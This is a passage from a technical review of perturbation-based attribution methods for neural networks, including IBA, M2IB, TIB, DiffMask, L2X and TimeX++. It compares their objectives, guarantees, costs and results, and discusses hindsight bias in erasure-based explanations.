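For a single image, each gate is λ = sigmoid(α), and gradient descent adjusts α. Every α starts at 5, so every gate starts at 0.993 and the network behaves almost as it does without a bottleneck. Schulz and colleagues copy the image ten times and draw different noise for each copy, which makes the gradient steadier. They then take ten steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 1, so the model processes 100 noisy copies in total. A network can also learn to predict the gates for any image, a method Schulz and colleagues call the Readout Bottleneck.

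Without smoothing, the gates overfit to a grid pattern, because pooling layers and convolutions that move more than one location at a time do not use parts of their input. The optimisation closes the gates at those parts, so the heatmap reflects the network's architecture as well as the picture's content. Schulz and colleagues therefore blur the gates with a Gaussian kernel at every step of the optimisation. This also averages the gradients of neighbouring gates, which blurring the finished heatmap would not do.

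A location's score is the sum of its features' bits over all channels, and interpolation enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the picture. Later layers have coarser grids, so their heatmaps are blurrier. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, Schulz and colleagues chose the end of the third block of layers. On one example picture, the monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero.

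The value of β requires some care, because L_I is a sum over all k features of the layer and is therefore orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy. Schulz and colleagues state β as a multiple of 1/k, which turns the sum into an average per feature. On ResNet-50 they found the following:

| β | Information per feature | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | | 76.0% |
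| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

At 1000/k or more, all information disappears and the heatmap is uniform. IBA uses 10/k, which did best in the paper's search. With this setting, it scored well against ten other methods in tests that remove parts of the image in order of importance.

Schulz and colleagues present the unit as an advantage, since bits allow comparisons between images and between models, but the absolute numbers deserve some suspicion. With every gate at 0.993, the formula for information per feature gives an average of 5.0 nats, while the paper lists 2.5 for this starting state without explanation. The totals also seem strange. The chosen layer of ResNet-50 has 28 × 28 locations with 512 channels each, so k is about 400,000, and an average of 0.098 adds up to tens of thousands of bits. Identifying one of the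 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits. Part of the excess must come from counting redundant features separately. Another part is probably real, because the later layers need a detailed pattern of activations and couldn't use a 10-bit class number. Comparing two locations in one heatmap is safer than reading either number as the amount of information the network used.

### What a score of zero guarantees

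Schulz and colleagues guarantee that if L_I is zero for an area, the network doesn't need information from that area for its prediction, but they add that the network might still use the area when there is no noise.

For λ above 0, the mixture is always narrower than Q, so the score in bits is positive. A score of zero for an area therefore means λ = 0 there, and the later layers receive random numbers unrelated to the picture. If the network still predicts the target class, it can do so without that area. This holds for all the zero-scored areas at once, since the noise replaces them all in the same run. Leave-one-out can't show this, because it removes only one word at a time.

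The guarantee holds only if the network still makes the same prediction with the gates applied. At β = 100/k most locations carry very little information, but the network gets the class right for only 42.7% of images. For the other images, a low score means only that the penalty on information was too high. Running the network with the final gates is an easy way to check this, and there's no reason to trust a heatmap without that check.

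A gate also never reaches exactly zero, because a sigmoid only approaches 0. Ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 1 typically move α by at most about 10, from 5 to −5, where λ is 0.007. One feature then contributes about 0.0001 bits. This is negligible for one feature but less obviously so for hundreds of thousands, and the proof covers only the exact zero. The paper's abstract extends the guarantee to regions "scored close to zero", which is reasonable in practice but doesn't follow from the proof.

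The guarantee also applies to locations in a layer, not to pixels. By the third block of ResNet-50, each location already combines information from a patch of the image larger than itself. Noise replaces the vectors at the tree's location, but neighbouring locations may still carry some information about the tree. Schulz and colleagues rely on convolutional networks roughly preserving position, so the heatmaps are a reasonable but inexact guide to the image.

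Most importantly, the network may use a region that it doesn't need. Schulz and colleagues motivate IBA with a picture of a locomotive for which a heatmap highlights the train tracks. They write that existing methods cannot guarantee that the network ignores the low-scored locomotive, but IBA can't guarantee this either. If the locomotive scores zero, the rest of the picture, including the tracks, is enough to predict the class, but the unmodified network may have relied on the locomotive as well. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with pictures that contain several copies of an object, where the optimisation may discard some of the evidence for the class.

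### Preserving one class or the whole output

In the table, ResNet-50 classifies 76.0% of the images correctly on its own and 98.4% with a bottleneck at β = 10/k, even though the bottleneck only removes information. Accuracy rises because the cross-entropy uses the correct label as its target and falls whenever that label's probability rises, so the optimisation also removes evidence against the label. For most of the images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, IBA finds gates that lead the network to the correct label.

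DiffMask's limit covers the output for all classes, so it can rule out a mask that makes the model more confident. Suppose a model gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and a mask raises "cat" to 0.99. The cross-entropy for "cat" falls from 0.51 to 0.01 nats, which is an improvement under IBA's objective. But the KL divergence from the original output is 1.18 nats, so DiffMask with a limit of 0.5 nats would reject the mask.

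IBA's cross-entropy loss takes a target class, so its heatmap can show what in the picture supports "dog" even though the model said "cat". A heatmap for each class may help to find the cause of an error. DiffMask's divergence is better suited to explaining why the model was undecided. That requires the evidence on both sides, and IBA's loss favors deleting the evidence against the target class. The difference comes from the loss, not the noise, so one could run IBA with DiffMask's divergence instead.

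### An earlier measure that preserves a hidden state

A year before IBA, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, used learned noise to measure how much of each input word a hidden state encodes. They add noise to the word vectors, x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ has mean zero and its own standard deviation σᵢ for each word. They keep all of xᵢ, so the noise has to grow large to drown out a word. With s for the original hidden state and Φ(x̃) for the one that the noisy words produce, they choose the σᵢ to minimise

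−Σ ln σᵢ + (1/(cK)) · E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S²

K is the number of dimensions in a word vector, and σ_S² is the typical variance of the hidden state. The first term rewards noise on every word, the second penalizes changes to the hidden state, and c sets the trade-off between them. In "It is very funny!", "It" can take a lot of noise, while "funny" can take very little.

If every word and the hidden state were single numbers, with s = Σ aᵢxᵢ, the minimum would be at

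σᵢ = σ_S · √(c/2) / |aᵢ|

so a word with ten times the weight tolerates a tenth of the noise. In a real network no such formula exists, and gradient descent has to find the σᵢ.

Guan and colleagues point out that this differs from attribution to the output. Their method measures how much information about a word is available in a layer, whether or not that information affects the prediction. For example, the hidden state could encode "film" precisely and the final layer could ignore it. Schulz and colleagues could therefore describe themselves, to the best of their knowledge, as the first to estimate the information used for attribution, even though Guan and colleagues had already applied noise and information theory to a different question.

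One of their tests has a known answer. They trained a small recurrent network to reverse sequences of the letters a, b, c and d, and it reached 81% accuracy. When the network is about to output a letter, its last hidden layer should encode the letter it has just produced and the part of the input where the next letter stands. The noise levels showed this reversed pattern clearly. Gradients showed it less clearly, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network, showed no clear pattern.

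On film reviews, the measured information decreased from layer to layer. In one sentence, BERT first discarded words like "to" and "it", then "enough" near the last layer, and kept "charm" and "memorable". Guan and colleagues also used the measure to diagnose badly chosen training settings. A transformer with a strong penalty on large weights encoded only the word "rare" in its last hidden layer, and with half the penalty it also encoded "charm". These word-level examples come from single sentences, so they illustrate the measure more than they establish anything about BERT.

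The scale has no natural zero, because σᵢ can grow without limit. Doubling σᵢ for a word with 768 dimensions adds 768 bits to the entropy, whatever the word. Schulz and colleagues set a zero by shrinking the signal as the noise grows, so that the output of a closed gate follows the reference distribution Q exactly.

### Several layers at once

IBA puts its bottleneck in one layer and scores only the information that passes through it. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that this neglects evidence a model gathers across layers. Their method, CoIBA, is for vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat the patches like words. It inserts bottlenecks into many layers (4 to 12 in their base model, 8 to 24 in the large one) and uses one shared set of gates for all of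 them. The rest resembles IBA, with ten Adam steps on batches of ten copies (supplementary material).

The information term now bounds how much each layer passes on to the next. From this bound, Hong and colleagues derive a stronger guarantee, that the discarded activations are unnecessary in every targeted layer. They also report more faithful heatmaps. However, because the layers share gates, a patch that matters in layer 5 but not in layer 10 has only one gate, so CoIBA's heatmap can show which patches matter but not when they stop mattering.

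### Image-text models without labels

IBA needs a target class, but some models don't have classes. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, has one encoder for images and one for text, and learned to give matching pairs similar vectors. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, use the caption in place of the label. Their method, M2IB, inserts a bottleneck into the image encoder and maximises

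cosine similarity(masked image, caption) − β · information

so the gates keep the parts of the image that bring its vector closer to the caption's. A second bottleneck in the text encoder does the same for the words of the caption, with the image as the target. As in IBA, each of the two optimisations takes ten steps on ten copies.

M2IB needs 100 forward passes and 1.2 seconds for an image-text pair, against about 2,300 passes and 7.8 seconds for RISE, which tries random masks. On chest X-rays with radiological descriptions, Wang and colleagues measured the IoU (overlap divided by union) between the highlighted area and boxes that mark the finding. M2IB reached 22.6%, slightly ahead of an attention-based method at 21.7% and plain gradients at 21.6%. M2IB did less well on text. When they kept only the highest-scored half of a description, its similarity to the image rose in 35% of cases,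 against 57% for RISE. Wang and colleagues explain that random masks can cover nearly all the possible subsets of a short text.

The noise in M2IB is cruder than in IBA. It has mean zero and a single variance σ², which Wang and colleagues tune, and the reference distribution Q is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This makes the bit counts less meaningful in two ways. First, a closed gate gives zero bits only if σ² is 1. At σ² = 0.1, one of the values in their search, it gives 1.0 bits even though it lets nothing through. Their best results all include σ² = 1, so this mostly isn't a problem in practice. Second, a feature with a high average value gets a high bit count even when it hardly varies. If a feature always stays close to 3, a half-open gate gives about 2.1 bits in M2IB, against 0.46 with noise that matches the feature. L_I is still an upper bound, but it is looser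 than in IBA.

Wang and colleagues warn that M2IB is sensitive to its settings, and their own search supports this. They scored 27 combinations of layer, β and σ² by fine-tuning CLIP on data without the highest-scored parts and measuring how much its performance dropped. On everyday photographs with captions, the scores ranged from 5.6 to 12.7, where higher is better. The best rival method scored 7.7 in the main comparison, though on a different sample, so M2IB could easily do worse than that method if its settings are poorly chosen.

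### When the caption doesn't match the image

M2IB assumes the caption describes the image correctly. If the caption is wrong, the objective still rewards the gates for keeping whatever raises the similarity, so the heatmap shows a connection that doesn't exist. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call this a forced explanation. They cite a large video dataset in which more than half of the clips don't match their captions.

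Their theoretical argument splits the mutual information between the masked image and the caption into one part from matching pairs, one part from mismatched pairs, and a term for how the image and caption both depend on whether the pair matches. Maximising the total therefore also rewards accidental correlations in the mismatched pairs. The split is an identity that holds for any dataset. It explains why the objective can favour worse heatmaps, but experiments are needed to show how much worse they get.

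Tempered Information Bottleneck (TIB) adds a small network that predicts a variance σ²(x) for each example. TIB divides the similarity term by this variance, so a pair with σ² = 4 gets a quarter of the usual reward for matching its caption, while the penalty on information stays the same. A further penalty on ln σ² prevents the network from predicting a high variance for every pair, which would mark them all as unreliable. The variance also sets the strength of the noise in the gates.

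To test this, Huang and colleagues took images from RefCOCO, a dataset in which phrases refer to marked objects. They altered the captions by either deleting one to three meaningful parts or replacing one part with something else from the same category. They then measured the IoU of each heatmap with the marked object over five random seeds.

| Caption | TIB | M2IB | Grad-CAM (gradient-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
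| Original | 16.3 ± 1.0 | 14.2 ± 2.2 | 8.9 ± 3.3 |
| Parts deleted | 14.2 ± 1.0 | 11.8 ± 2.1 | 7.4 ± 3.3 |
| One part replaced | 11.8 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 2.1 | 5.4 ± 3.2 |

TIB loses 27% of its score when part of the caption is replaced, while M2IB loses 39%. This fits the theory. But TIB also scores higher on the original captions, where mismatch shouldn't matter much, so some of its advantage must have another source. An experiment that fixed the variance instead of learning it also supports this. The share of examples in which the highlighted part alone increases the model's confidence fell by 4.2 points for original captions and 4.1 points for captions with a replaced part.

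Other results suggest that the variance does track reliability. Reversing it, so that reliable pairs got a high variance, lowered performance by 3.4 points on original captions and 8.4 points on altered captions, in which a part had been replaced. Huang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite captions in vaguer but still correct words, turning "A busy bus station" into a long phrase about a transit hub. With more optimisation steps, the predicted variance fell for these captions but stayed high for the altered ones, so the network seems to distinguish difficult but correct captions from wrong ones.

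The test doesn't quite measure forced explanations, because most of an altered caption still fits the image, and the right heatmap for a caption with one wrong word is debatable. A caption unrelated to the image would be a clearer test, because a good method should highlight almost nothing. Huang and colleagues show this case only in an example picture and don't measure it over many pairs.

TIB also loses some of the advantages of measuring importance in bits. Huang and colleagues concede that when the noise level depends on the input, it may itself carry information about the input past the gates. And if the reference distribution is still the standard normal from M2IB, a fully closed gate in an example with σ² = 4 scores 1.2 bits, so a score of zero no longer identifies the features that the model can do without.

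## Networks that predict the mask for each input

IBA optimises its gates from scratch for every image. The alternative is to train a network once, on a whole dataset, to output the gates for any input. Researchers call this amortisation because the computation used in training is spread over many inputs.

A per-example method solves a separate problem for each input x, while an amortized method solves one problem for the dataset:

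per example:  min over gates of cost(x, gates)
amortized:  min over φ of Σ cost(x, g_φ(x))

Here φ denotes the parameters of the predictor g, and the sum runs over the training inputs. A separate search for each input could choose any gates that the predictor outputs, so a perfect search always reaches a loss at least as low. De Cao and colleagues still prefer the predictor because it can drop a token only if the information it receives indicates that the token is droppable. They intend this restriction as a defence against hindsight bias.

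Some predictors use the explained model's own hidden states, and others use only the raw input. This choice matters because if a predictor uses states from layers later than the one under examination, its mask can depend on results the model had not yet computed at that layer. The designs also differ in whether the researcher fixes the number of kept inputs in advance.

### DiffMask's probe

DiffMask attaches its predictor, called a probe, to the model it explains. For a model with L layers, the probe consists of L + 1 small classifiers, one for the token embeddings and one for each layer of hidden states. BERT's base version therefore needs 13 and its large version 25. The unmodified model runs once on the sentence, and the probe receives the resulting states. For token i, the classifier at layer k computes

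γ = 10 · tanh(NN([xᵢ ; hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾])) + bias

where [xᵢ ; hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾] is the token's embedding joined to its hidden state at layer k. NN is a network with a single hidden layer, a quarter as wide as BERT's own states (192 units for the base version). The function tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so γ stays within 10 of the bias. A Hard Concrete gate with this γ produces the classifier's vote vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ on whether to keep the token.

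To get a mask for a chosen layer ℓ, DiffMask multiplies the votes of all layers up to ℓ:

zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ · vᵢ⁽¹⁾ · … · vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The product is zero if any factor is zero, so any layer up to ℓ can drop the token. The mask applies to the input embeddings, even though it is computed from hidden states in higher layers. The model then runs again on the masked sentence, and the change in its output is used to train the classifiers.

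If the classifiers for the embeddings and the first three layers keep a token with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, the token's scores at those depths are the running products 0.99, 0.94, 0.28 and 0.25. The fairly high probability at layer 3 can't undo the drop at layer 2, because multiplying by a probability never raises a score. Scores therefore can't rise from one layer to the next, whatever the model does. Tokens gradually disappear from a heatmap partly because of this multiplication, so the informative part is when each one disappears.

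The product also explains why the starting bias of 5 matters so much. With this bias and the rest of γ near zero, each vote keeps a token with probability 0.995, and all 13 keep it with probability 0.94. With a bias of 0, these probabilities would be 0.58 and less than 0.001, so nearly every sentence would reach BERT with no tokens left. Training could hardly recover, because a zero from one classifier also blocks the gradient to all the others.

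The paper describes the input to each classifier in two ways. In the main text, the classifier at layer ℓ receives all the states up to that layer. In the formula above, which comes from the appendix, it receives only the token's embedding and its state at one layer. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the product makes the final mask depend on all the layers up to ℓ in both cases. De Cao and colleagues also tried other architectures in their published code and found that the results didn't change much. But the appendix version supports a stronger interpretation, because a classifier whose input comes from only one position can get information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT has already moved it into that position.

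When the probe masks hidden states instead of inputs, the classifier for layer ℓ takes that layer's states as input, without the embeddings. Its mask replaces states in the same layer with a vector b⁽ˡ⁾ learned for that layer, and the model recomputes only the layers above. The votes are not multiplied together, because the aim is to find out whether a state's usefulness can be predicted from the state itself.

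Training on a dataset also weakens the limit on the change in output. De Cao and colleagues state the limit m for each sentence, but they optimise with a single multiplier λ, which responds to the average divergence. Some sentences can therefore exceed the limit while others stay below it. If nine sentences have a divergence of 0.2 nats and a tenth has 3.2, the average is 0.5, the limit they use for sentiment classification. The tenth mask has almost certainly changed the model's prediction, but the objective does not enforce the limit on that sentence separately.

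### The Readout Bottleneck

Schulz and colleagues also trained a predictor for their noise gates. In a first pass without noise, the image classifier produces feature maps at several depths. Bilinear interpolation resizes them all to the grid of the layer that will receive the noise. A small network of three 1×1 convolutions then outputs a gate λ for every feature, and a second pass inserts the noise. Each 1×1 convolution combines only the channels at one location, but the predictor can still use wider context because each location in a deep feature map summarises a large area of the image.

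For ResNet-50, the Readout Bottleneck's mask predictor reads four feature maps, from the bottleneck's own layer up to the last block of convolutions, and also the final layer, which produces the class scores. The gates can therefore depend on the model's output. De Cao and colleagues object that this makes the method prone to hindsight bias; their own probe for layer ℓ reads no layer above ℓ. The Readout Bottleneck is suited to finding which features the model needs for an output it has already produced, but it can't show what the model could already discard at an early layer.

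The number of open gates isn't fixed. Schulz and colleagues train the predictor with the same loss as before, at β = 10/k, so it may keep more information from a difficult picture than from an easy one.

### Predictors that read only the input

An earlier method, L2X, fixes the number. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a separate network, the explainer, to pick the k inputs that are most informative about the model's output. They leave the choice of k to the user. If S is the selected subset and Y the output, the aim is to maximise the mutual information I(X_S ; Y). They prove that the best explainer picks, for each x, the subset that minimises

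E[ log 1/P(Y | x_S) | x ]

which is the average surprise at the model's output for someone who sees only the selected inputs. P(Y | x_S) isn't the model's output on a masked sentence. It is the distribution of outputs over all sentences that share the selected words. If "wonderful" is selected, it covers every review with "wonderful" in the same place.

Nobody can compute this distribution for a realistic model, so Chen and colleagues train a second network to approximate it. This network receives the input with unselected features set to zero and learns to reproduce the explained model's output. The average log-probability it assigns to that output is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information, so training both networks to raise the bound also improves the selection. *Explaining by Removing* points out that L2X implicitly trains a surrogate, and that the information-theoretic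 interpretation holds only if the surrogate matches the true conditional distribution.

L2X therefore never runs the explained model on a masked input. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients or hidden states. However, the selected words are sufficient for the surrogate, which may have learned to rely on cues that the model itself wouldn't use.

L2X can also select the same input more than once. During training it makes k independent draws of one input each, from a relaxed distribution like the ones behind Hard Concrete gates, and takes the largest value at each position. If k is 2 and the explainer splits all its weight equally between "wonderful" and "excellent", both draws pick the same word half the time. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) includes a film review where L2X's selection cut the sentiment model's confidence from 0.93 to 0.52,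 although the review had fewer than k words. A sampler that avoids duplicates improved on L2X by up to 1%, so duplicates are probably not L2X's main limitation.

I think a fixed k is more limiting. Explaining a negative label for "Not a good film" takes two words, while one adjective is enough for the earlier sentence about the cast. With k = 1 the first explanation is incomplete, and with k = 2 the second contains an unnecessary word. The number of relevant words varies between real sentences, but one of Chen and colleagues' synthetic datasets avoids this difficulty because every example has five relevant features. The first feature decides whether features 2 to 5 or 6 to 9 determine the label.

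Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, replace the fixed number with a range. They designed their explainer for text and text-like inputs, but tested it only on DNA. The explained model is a genomic language model that assigns sequences of 250 tokens, each six bases long, to a superkingdom, phylum and genus. The explainer is a small bidirectional LSTM that reads the tokens and outputs one mask per class, with gates between 0 and 1 that multiply the token embeddings. Its cost has four terms:

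- the cross-entropy of the correct class when the model sees the masked sequence;
- a penalty if the model still makes a confident prediction from the inverted mask, which exposes what the mask hides;
- a penalty on the average gate, with further penalties if the mask covers less than a minimum or more than a maximum share of the sequence;
- a penalty on differences between neighbouring gates, which favours continuous stretches.

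In the additive classifier, the penalty on inverted masks favours keeping both adjectives, because keeping only "wonderful" would leave "excellent" in the inverted mask and the classifier would still be confident. The explainer is thus trained to select evidence that is sufficient for the prediction and whose removal destroys it, whereas DiffMask's objective requires only sufficiency.

TimeX++, from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, explains classifiers of measurements over time, such as electrocardiograms. A transformer reads the series and outputs a probability π of keeping each value. Training samples a strictly on/off mask, and the gradient bypasses the sampling step. The size of the mask depends on a preset share r through a penalty for each value,

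π · ln(π/r) + (1 − π) · ln((1 − π)/(1 − r))

which is zero at π = r. Zheng and colleagues describe this as enforcing sparsity, but their default for attribution is r = 0.5. At that setting, keeping a value for certain and dropping it for certain both cost 0.69 nats, so the penalty doesn't favour small masks at all. At r = 0.1, their default for a different task, keeping a value costs 2.30 nats and dropping it costs 0.11.

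TimeX++ also avoids feeding the masked series directly to the classifier. A second network turns it into a complete series that resembles the training data, and the classifier must give this series the same label as the original. However, the second network also reads the original series, so it may pass on information that the mask was supposed to remove.

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Reads the explained model's states | Reads layers later than the one examined | Number of kept inputs |
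|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMask | Yes | No | Varies, subject to a limit on the change in output |
| Readout Bottleneck | Yes | Yes, up to the class scores | Varies with the price β |
| L2X | No | No | k, chosen by the user |
| Berman and colleagues' explainer | No | No | Varies within a preset range |
| TimeX++ | No | No | Varies, with a pull towards a preset share |

The three designs that read only the input have access to all of it, so a separate explainer may learn to identify the words that decide the label in a different way from the explained model. De Cao and colleagues therefore argue that L2X can't reveal how decisions form across layers, and the same applies to the two designs from 2026.

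### What a trained predictor saves

IBA's per-example version runs the model on 100 noisy samples for each image. The trained Readout Bottleneck needs one pass through the model, plus the small readout network. L2X needs one pass through its explainer. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on many altered copies of an input, needs thousands of model evaluations.

Training the readout network takes computation, so how much the network saves overall depends on how many inputs need explaining. Schulz and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images, for 20 epochs according to the main text and 10 according to their list of settings. Even 10 epochs process 12.8 million images, which is as many noisy samples as the per-example method uses to explain 128,000 images. For a few hundred images, the per-example method takes much less computation.

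When the alternative is slow, a trained explainer soon saves enough time to make up for its training. Berman and colleagues trained theirs in 15 hours and 40 minutes, and it then produced masks for 103,638 test sequences in 20 minutes, about 12 milliseconds each. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three taxonomic ranks, so the whole test set would take 94 days without parallel processing. At that rate, the explainer made up for its training time after roughly 720 sequences. Zheng and colleagues compared TimeX++ with Dynamask, which optimises a mask for each series separately. On three real-world datasets, TimeX++ was between 650 and 4,150 times faster at explaining, after 3 to 15 minutes of training per fold.

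### What it costs in quality

To measure how well a heatmap locates an object, Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 ImageNet pictures with a box around the object. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the heatmap's n highest-valued pixels that lie inside it.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example bottleneck | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout Bottleneck | 0.484 | 0.437 |
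| Best method other than IBA | 0.468 | 0.441 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The trained predictor loses most of the per-example version's lead over older methods, and on VGG-16 it does slightly worse than one of them. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-example version in general.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of amortization, though, because the readout's bottleneck is at an earlier layer than the per-example one in both networks. The box-based evaluation also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

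The drop in the model's accuracy is more worrying. At β = 10/k, ResNet-50 classifies 66.0% of pictures correctly with the readout's gates, against 76.0% without a bottleneck and 98.4% with per-example gates. The readout network has no label for a new picture, so it can't remove the evidence against the right class as precisely as the per-example optimisation does. But the fall from 76.0% to 66.0% means its gates also discard evidence the model needs. At β = 1/k, the gates let through almost three times as much information, and accuracy is 73.5%.

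DiffMask did better on this point. On validation sentences, BERT's F1 score for sentiment went from 37.9% to 38.3% when 46.3% of the input tokens were masked. This shows that the predictor generalises to new sentences from the same dataset, although a similar F1 score can hide changed predictions on individual sentences. The scores DiffMask gave input tokens also varied little across five training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

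Berman and colleagues' masks preserve accuracy only when they are soft. The model's balanced accuracy at predicting the superkingdom is 98.4% with the predicted masks and 99.1% without a mask. Rounding every mask value to 0 or 1 lowers it to 76.4%, even though about two thirds of the tokens remain fully visible. For the phylum, accuracy falls from 95.5% to 52.6%. The mask values rarely reach zero, so the model evidently gets much of its evidence from tokens that the mask only dims, and a low value does not mean that a token is irrelevant.

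Amortized masks aren't always worse than masks optimised separately for each input. On FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset in which the relevant parts of each series are known, the amortized method TimeX++ reached an AUPRC (a summary of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.891, against 0.220 for Dynamask, which optimises each mask separately. The methods also have different objectives, so the gap is only weak evidence about amortization itself, but it shows that separate optimisation doesn't guarantee a good mask.

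### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose the additive classifier also gives 3 points to "refund", and someone trains a mask predictor for the classifier on film reviews, where the word never appears. Training then gives the predictor no signal to keep "refund", so its gate for the word on a product review is more or less arbitrary. A per-example search would keep the word if the prediction depended on it, because dropping it would change the output.

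DiffMask's probe might handle such a case better than a separate explainer. If BERT represents "refund" much as it represents other opinion words, the probe could recognise the hidden state even if the word wasn't in its training data. This is a guess, as De Cao and colleagues didn't test it.

There is little evidence on how these predictors handle unfamiliar inputs. De Cao and colleagues, Schulz and colleagues, and Berman and colleagues all evaluated their predictors on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Berman and colleagues also drew their test sequences in proportion to the genera in the full dataset, which keeps the test set similar to the training data. Zheng and colleagues report tests of distribution shift, but these measure whether the masked series still resemble the original data, not how the predictor behaves on a new kind of series.

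A change in the model causes a similar problem. Schulz and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's weights with random ones to see whether the heatmaps would change, but they didn't retrain the readout network, and they warn that its results in that test mean little. A predictor trained for one version of a model may also give misleading masks after the model is fine-tuned further, whereas a per-example method can be run directly on the new version.

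Rerunning the model with the predicted mask detects some of these failures, and a few steps of per-example optimisation may then repair the mask. This check misses a predictor that keeps everything when the input is unfamiliar, because a full mask preserves the output exactly. Comparing the mask's size with typical sizes on the training data can help detect this.

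## Why an input that can be dropped may still have been used

Training a network to predict masks was meant to save time and to avoid hindsight bias, an error in the reasoning behind erasure that would remain even if exact search were instant.

### From "not needed" to "not used"

Suppose erasure has reduced an input to a small subset S, and someone concludes that the model ignored the rest. The reasoning has four steps:

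1. On the full input x, the model gives the output y.
2. When a mask replaces everything outside S, the model still gives y, or something very close to it.
3. Therefore the model doesn't need the inputs outside S to produce y.
4. Therefore the model didn't use those inputs when it processed x.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and step 3 follows from them, at least for the replacement value used in the experiment. Step 4 is about the run on the full input, but the evidence comes from a run on a different input. Step 4 therefore requires assuming that a model uses no more of its input than it needs.

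The additive classifier, which gives 3 points each for "wonderful" and "excellent", is a counterexample to this assumption. Keeping only "wonderful" preserves the positive label, so by this reasoning the classifier didn't use "excellent". Keeping only "excellent" also preserves the label, so the classifier didn't use "wonderful" either. The other words contribute no points, so the classifier would have used no part of the sentence. But removing both adjectives lowers the probability of the positive label from 0.998 to 0.5, so that conclusion is false and the argument is invalid.

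The search has the benefit of hindsight because it starts from the finished output and looks for any smaller input that reproduces it, whereas the model has no output to start from. De Cao and colleagues point out that the fact that a model can do without an input doesn't mean that the model "knows" this. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) describes hindsight bias as a form of overfitting, in which a search that treats each example separately prunes parts that matter because some smaller alternative happens to give a similar prediction.

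### A network that compares two counts

To measure the error, De Cao and colleagues chose a task simple enough for them to work out the correct explanation. The input is a sequence of digits from 0 to 9, plus a query that names two digits, n and m. A small network predicts whether n occurs more often than m. In their example, the sequence is 8 8 3 1 3 9, n is 8 and m is 1, so the correct answer is yes.

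A feed-forward layer first processes each digit separately, together with the query, and outputs a hidden state of two numbers. A GRU, a recurrent layer that updates a running summary, then processes these states from left to right. A linear layer computes the answer from the GRU's last state. The network answers more than 99% of the test sequences correctly.

The hidden states have only two numbers each, so De Cao and colleagues could plot them. A straight line separates the states of the digits in the query from the states of all other digits, so the feed-forward layer evidently identifies which digits matter. It can't count them because it processes one digit at a time (they avoided a second recurrent layer to ensure this). The counting must therefore happen in the GRU, which needs every 8 and every 1 to do it. The correct attribution gives equal shares to the hidden states of all the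 8s and 1s, a third each in the example, and nothing to the 3s and the 9.

This derivation is convincing about which states matter, because the GRU has no information about the digits still to come and so can't stop counting early. Assigning equal shares is closer to a convention, because high accuracy doesn't prove that every digit changes the GRU's summary by the same amount.

Exact erasure keeps a single digit in every sequence. In the example it keeps one 8, since one 8 against no 1s still gives "yes". The comparison also includes integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. De Cao and colleagues report two divergences between the correct shares and each method's shares, in nats, averaged over the test set:

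| Method | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure | undefined | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| IBA | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| Guan and colleagues' noise method | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| DiffMask | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The KL divergence is undefined for erasure because erasure gives no weight to states that should have some. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, so it is always finite and never exceeds 0.69. Putting all the weight on one 8 gives 0.32 in the example and would give 0.22 in a sequence with only two relevant digits. An average of 0.27 is therefore what one would expect from a method that finds one relevant digit out of two or three.

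IBA does better than Guan and colleagues' method on one measure and worse on the other, so the table doesn't show which is better overall. Both sometimes give low scores to 8s or 1s that the network had to count. DiffMask does much better than either of them on both measures.

### One rule for every sequence

DiffMask avoids the error because its probe has to apply the same rule to every sequence. The feed-forward layer gives both 8s in the example the same hidden state, since it receives the same digit and query each time, so a classifier that reads one state at a time can't treat them differently. Dropping every 1 would leave the answer for 8 8 3 1 3 9 unchanged, but it would change the answer for 8 1 1 from "no" to "yes", which training penalises. The smallest mask that preserves the answer for every sequence keeps all the 8s and all the 1s.

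Which digits the probe keeps also depends on its input. It keeps all six when given only the digits' embeddings, which don't contain the query, but drops the 3s and the 9 when given the hidden states. De Cao and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layer acts as a filter, which a single heatmap for the whole network can't show.

The task also suits DiffMask, though, because a rule applied to one state at a time can express the correct attribution exactly, which isn't guaranteed in a real model. The methods that search separately for each input fail even on this simple problem, so the result is stronger evidence against them than for DiffMask.

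### Counting edges in a graph

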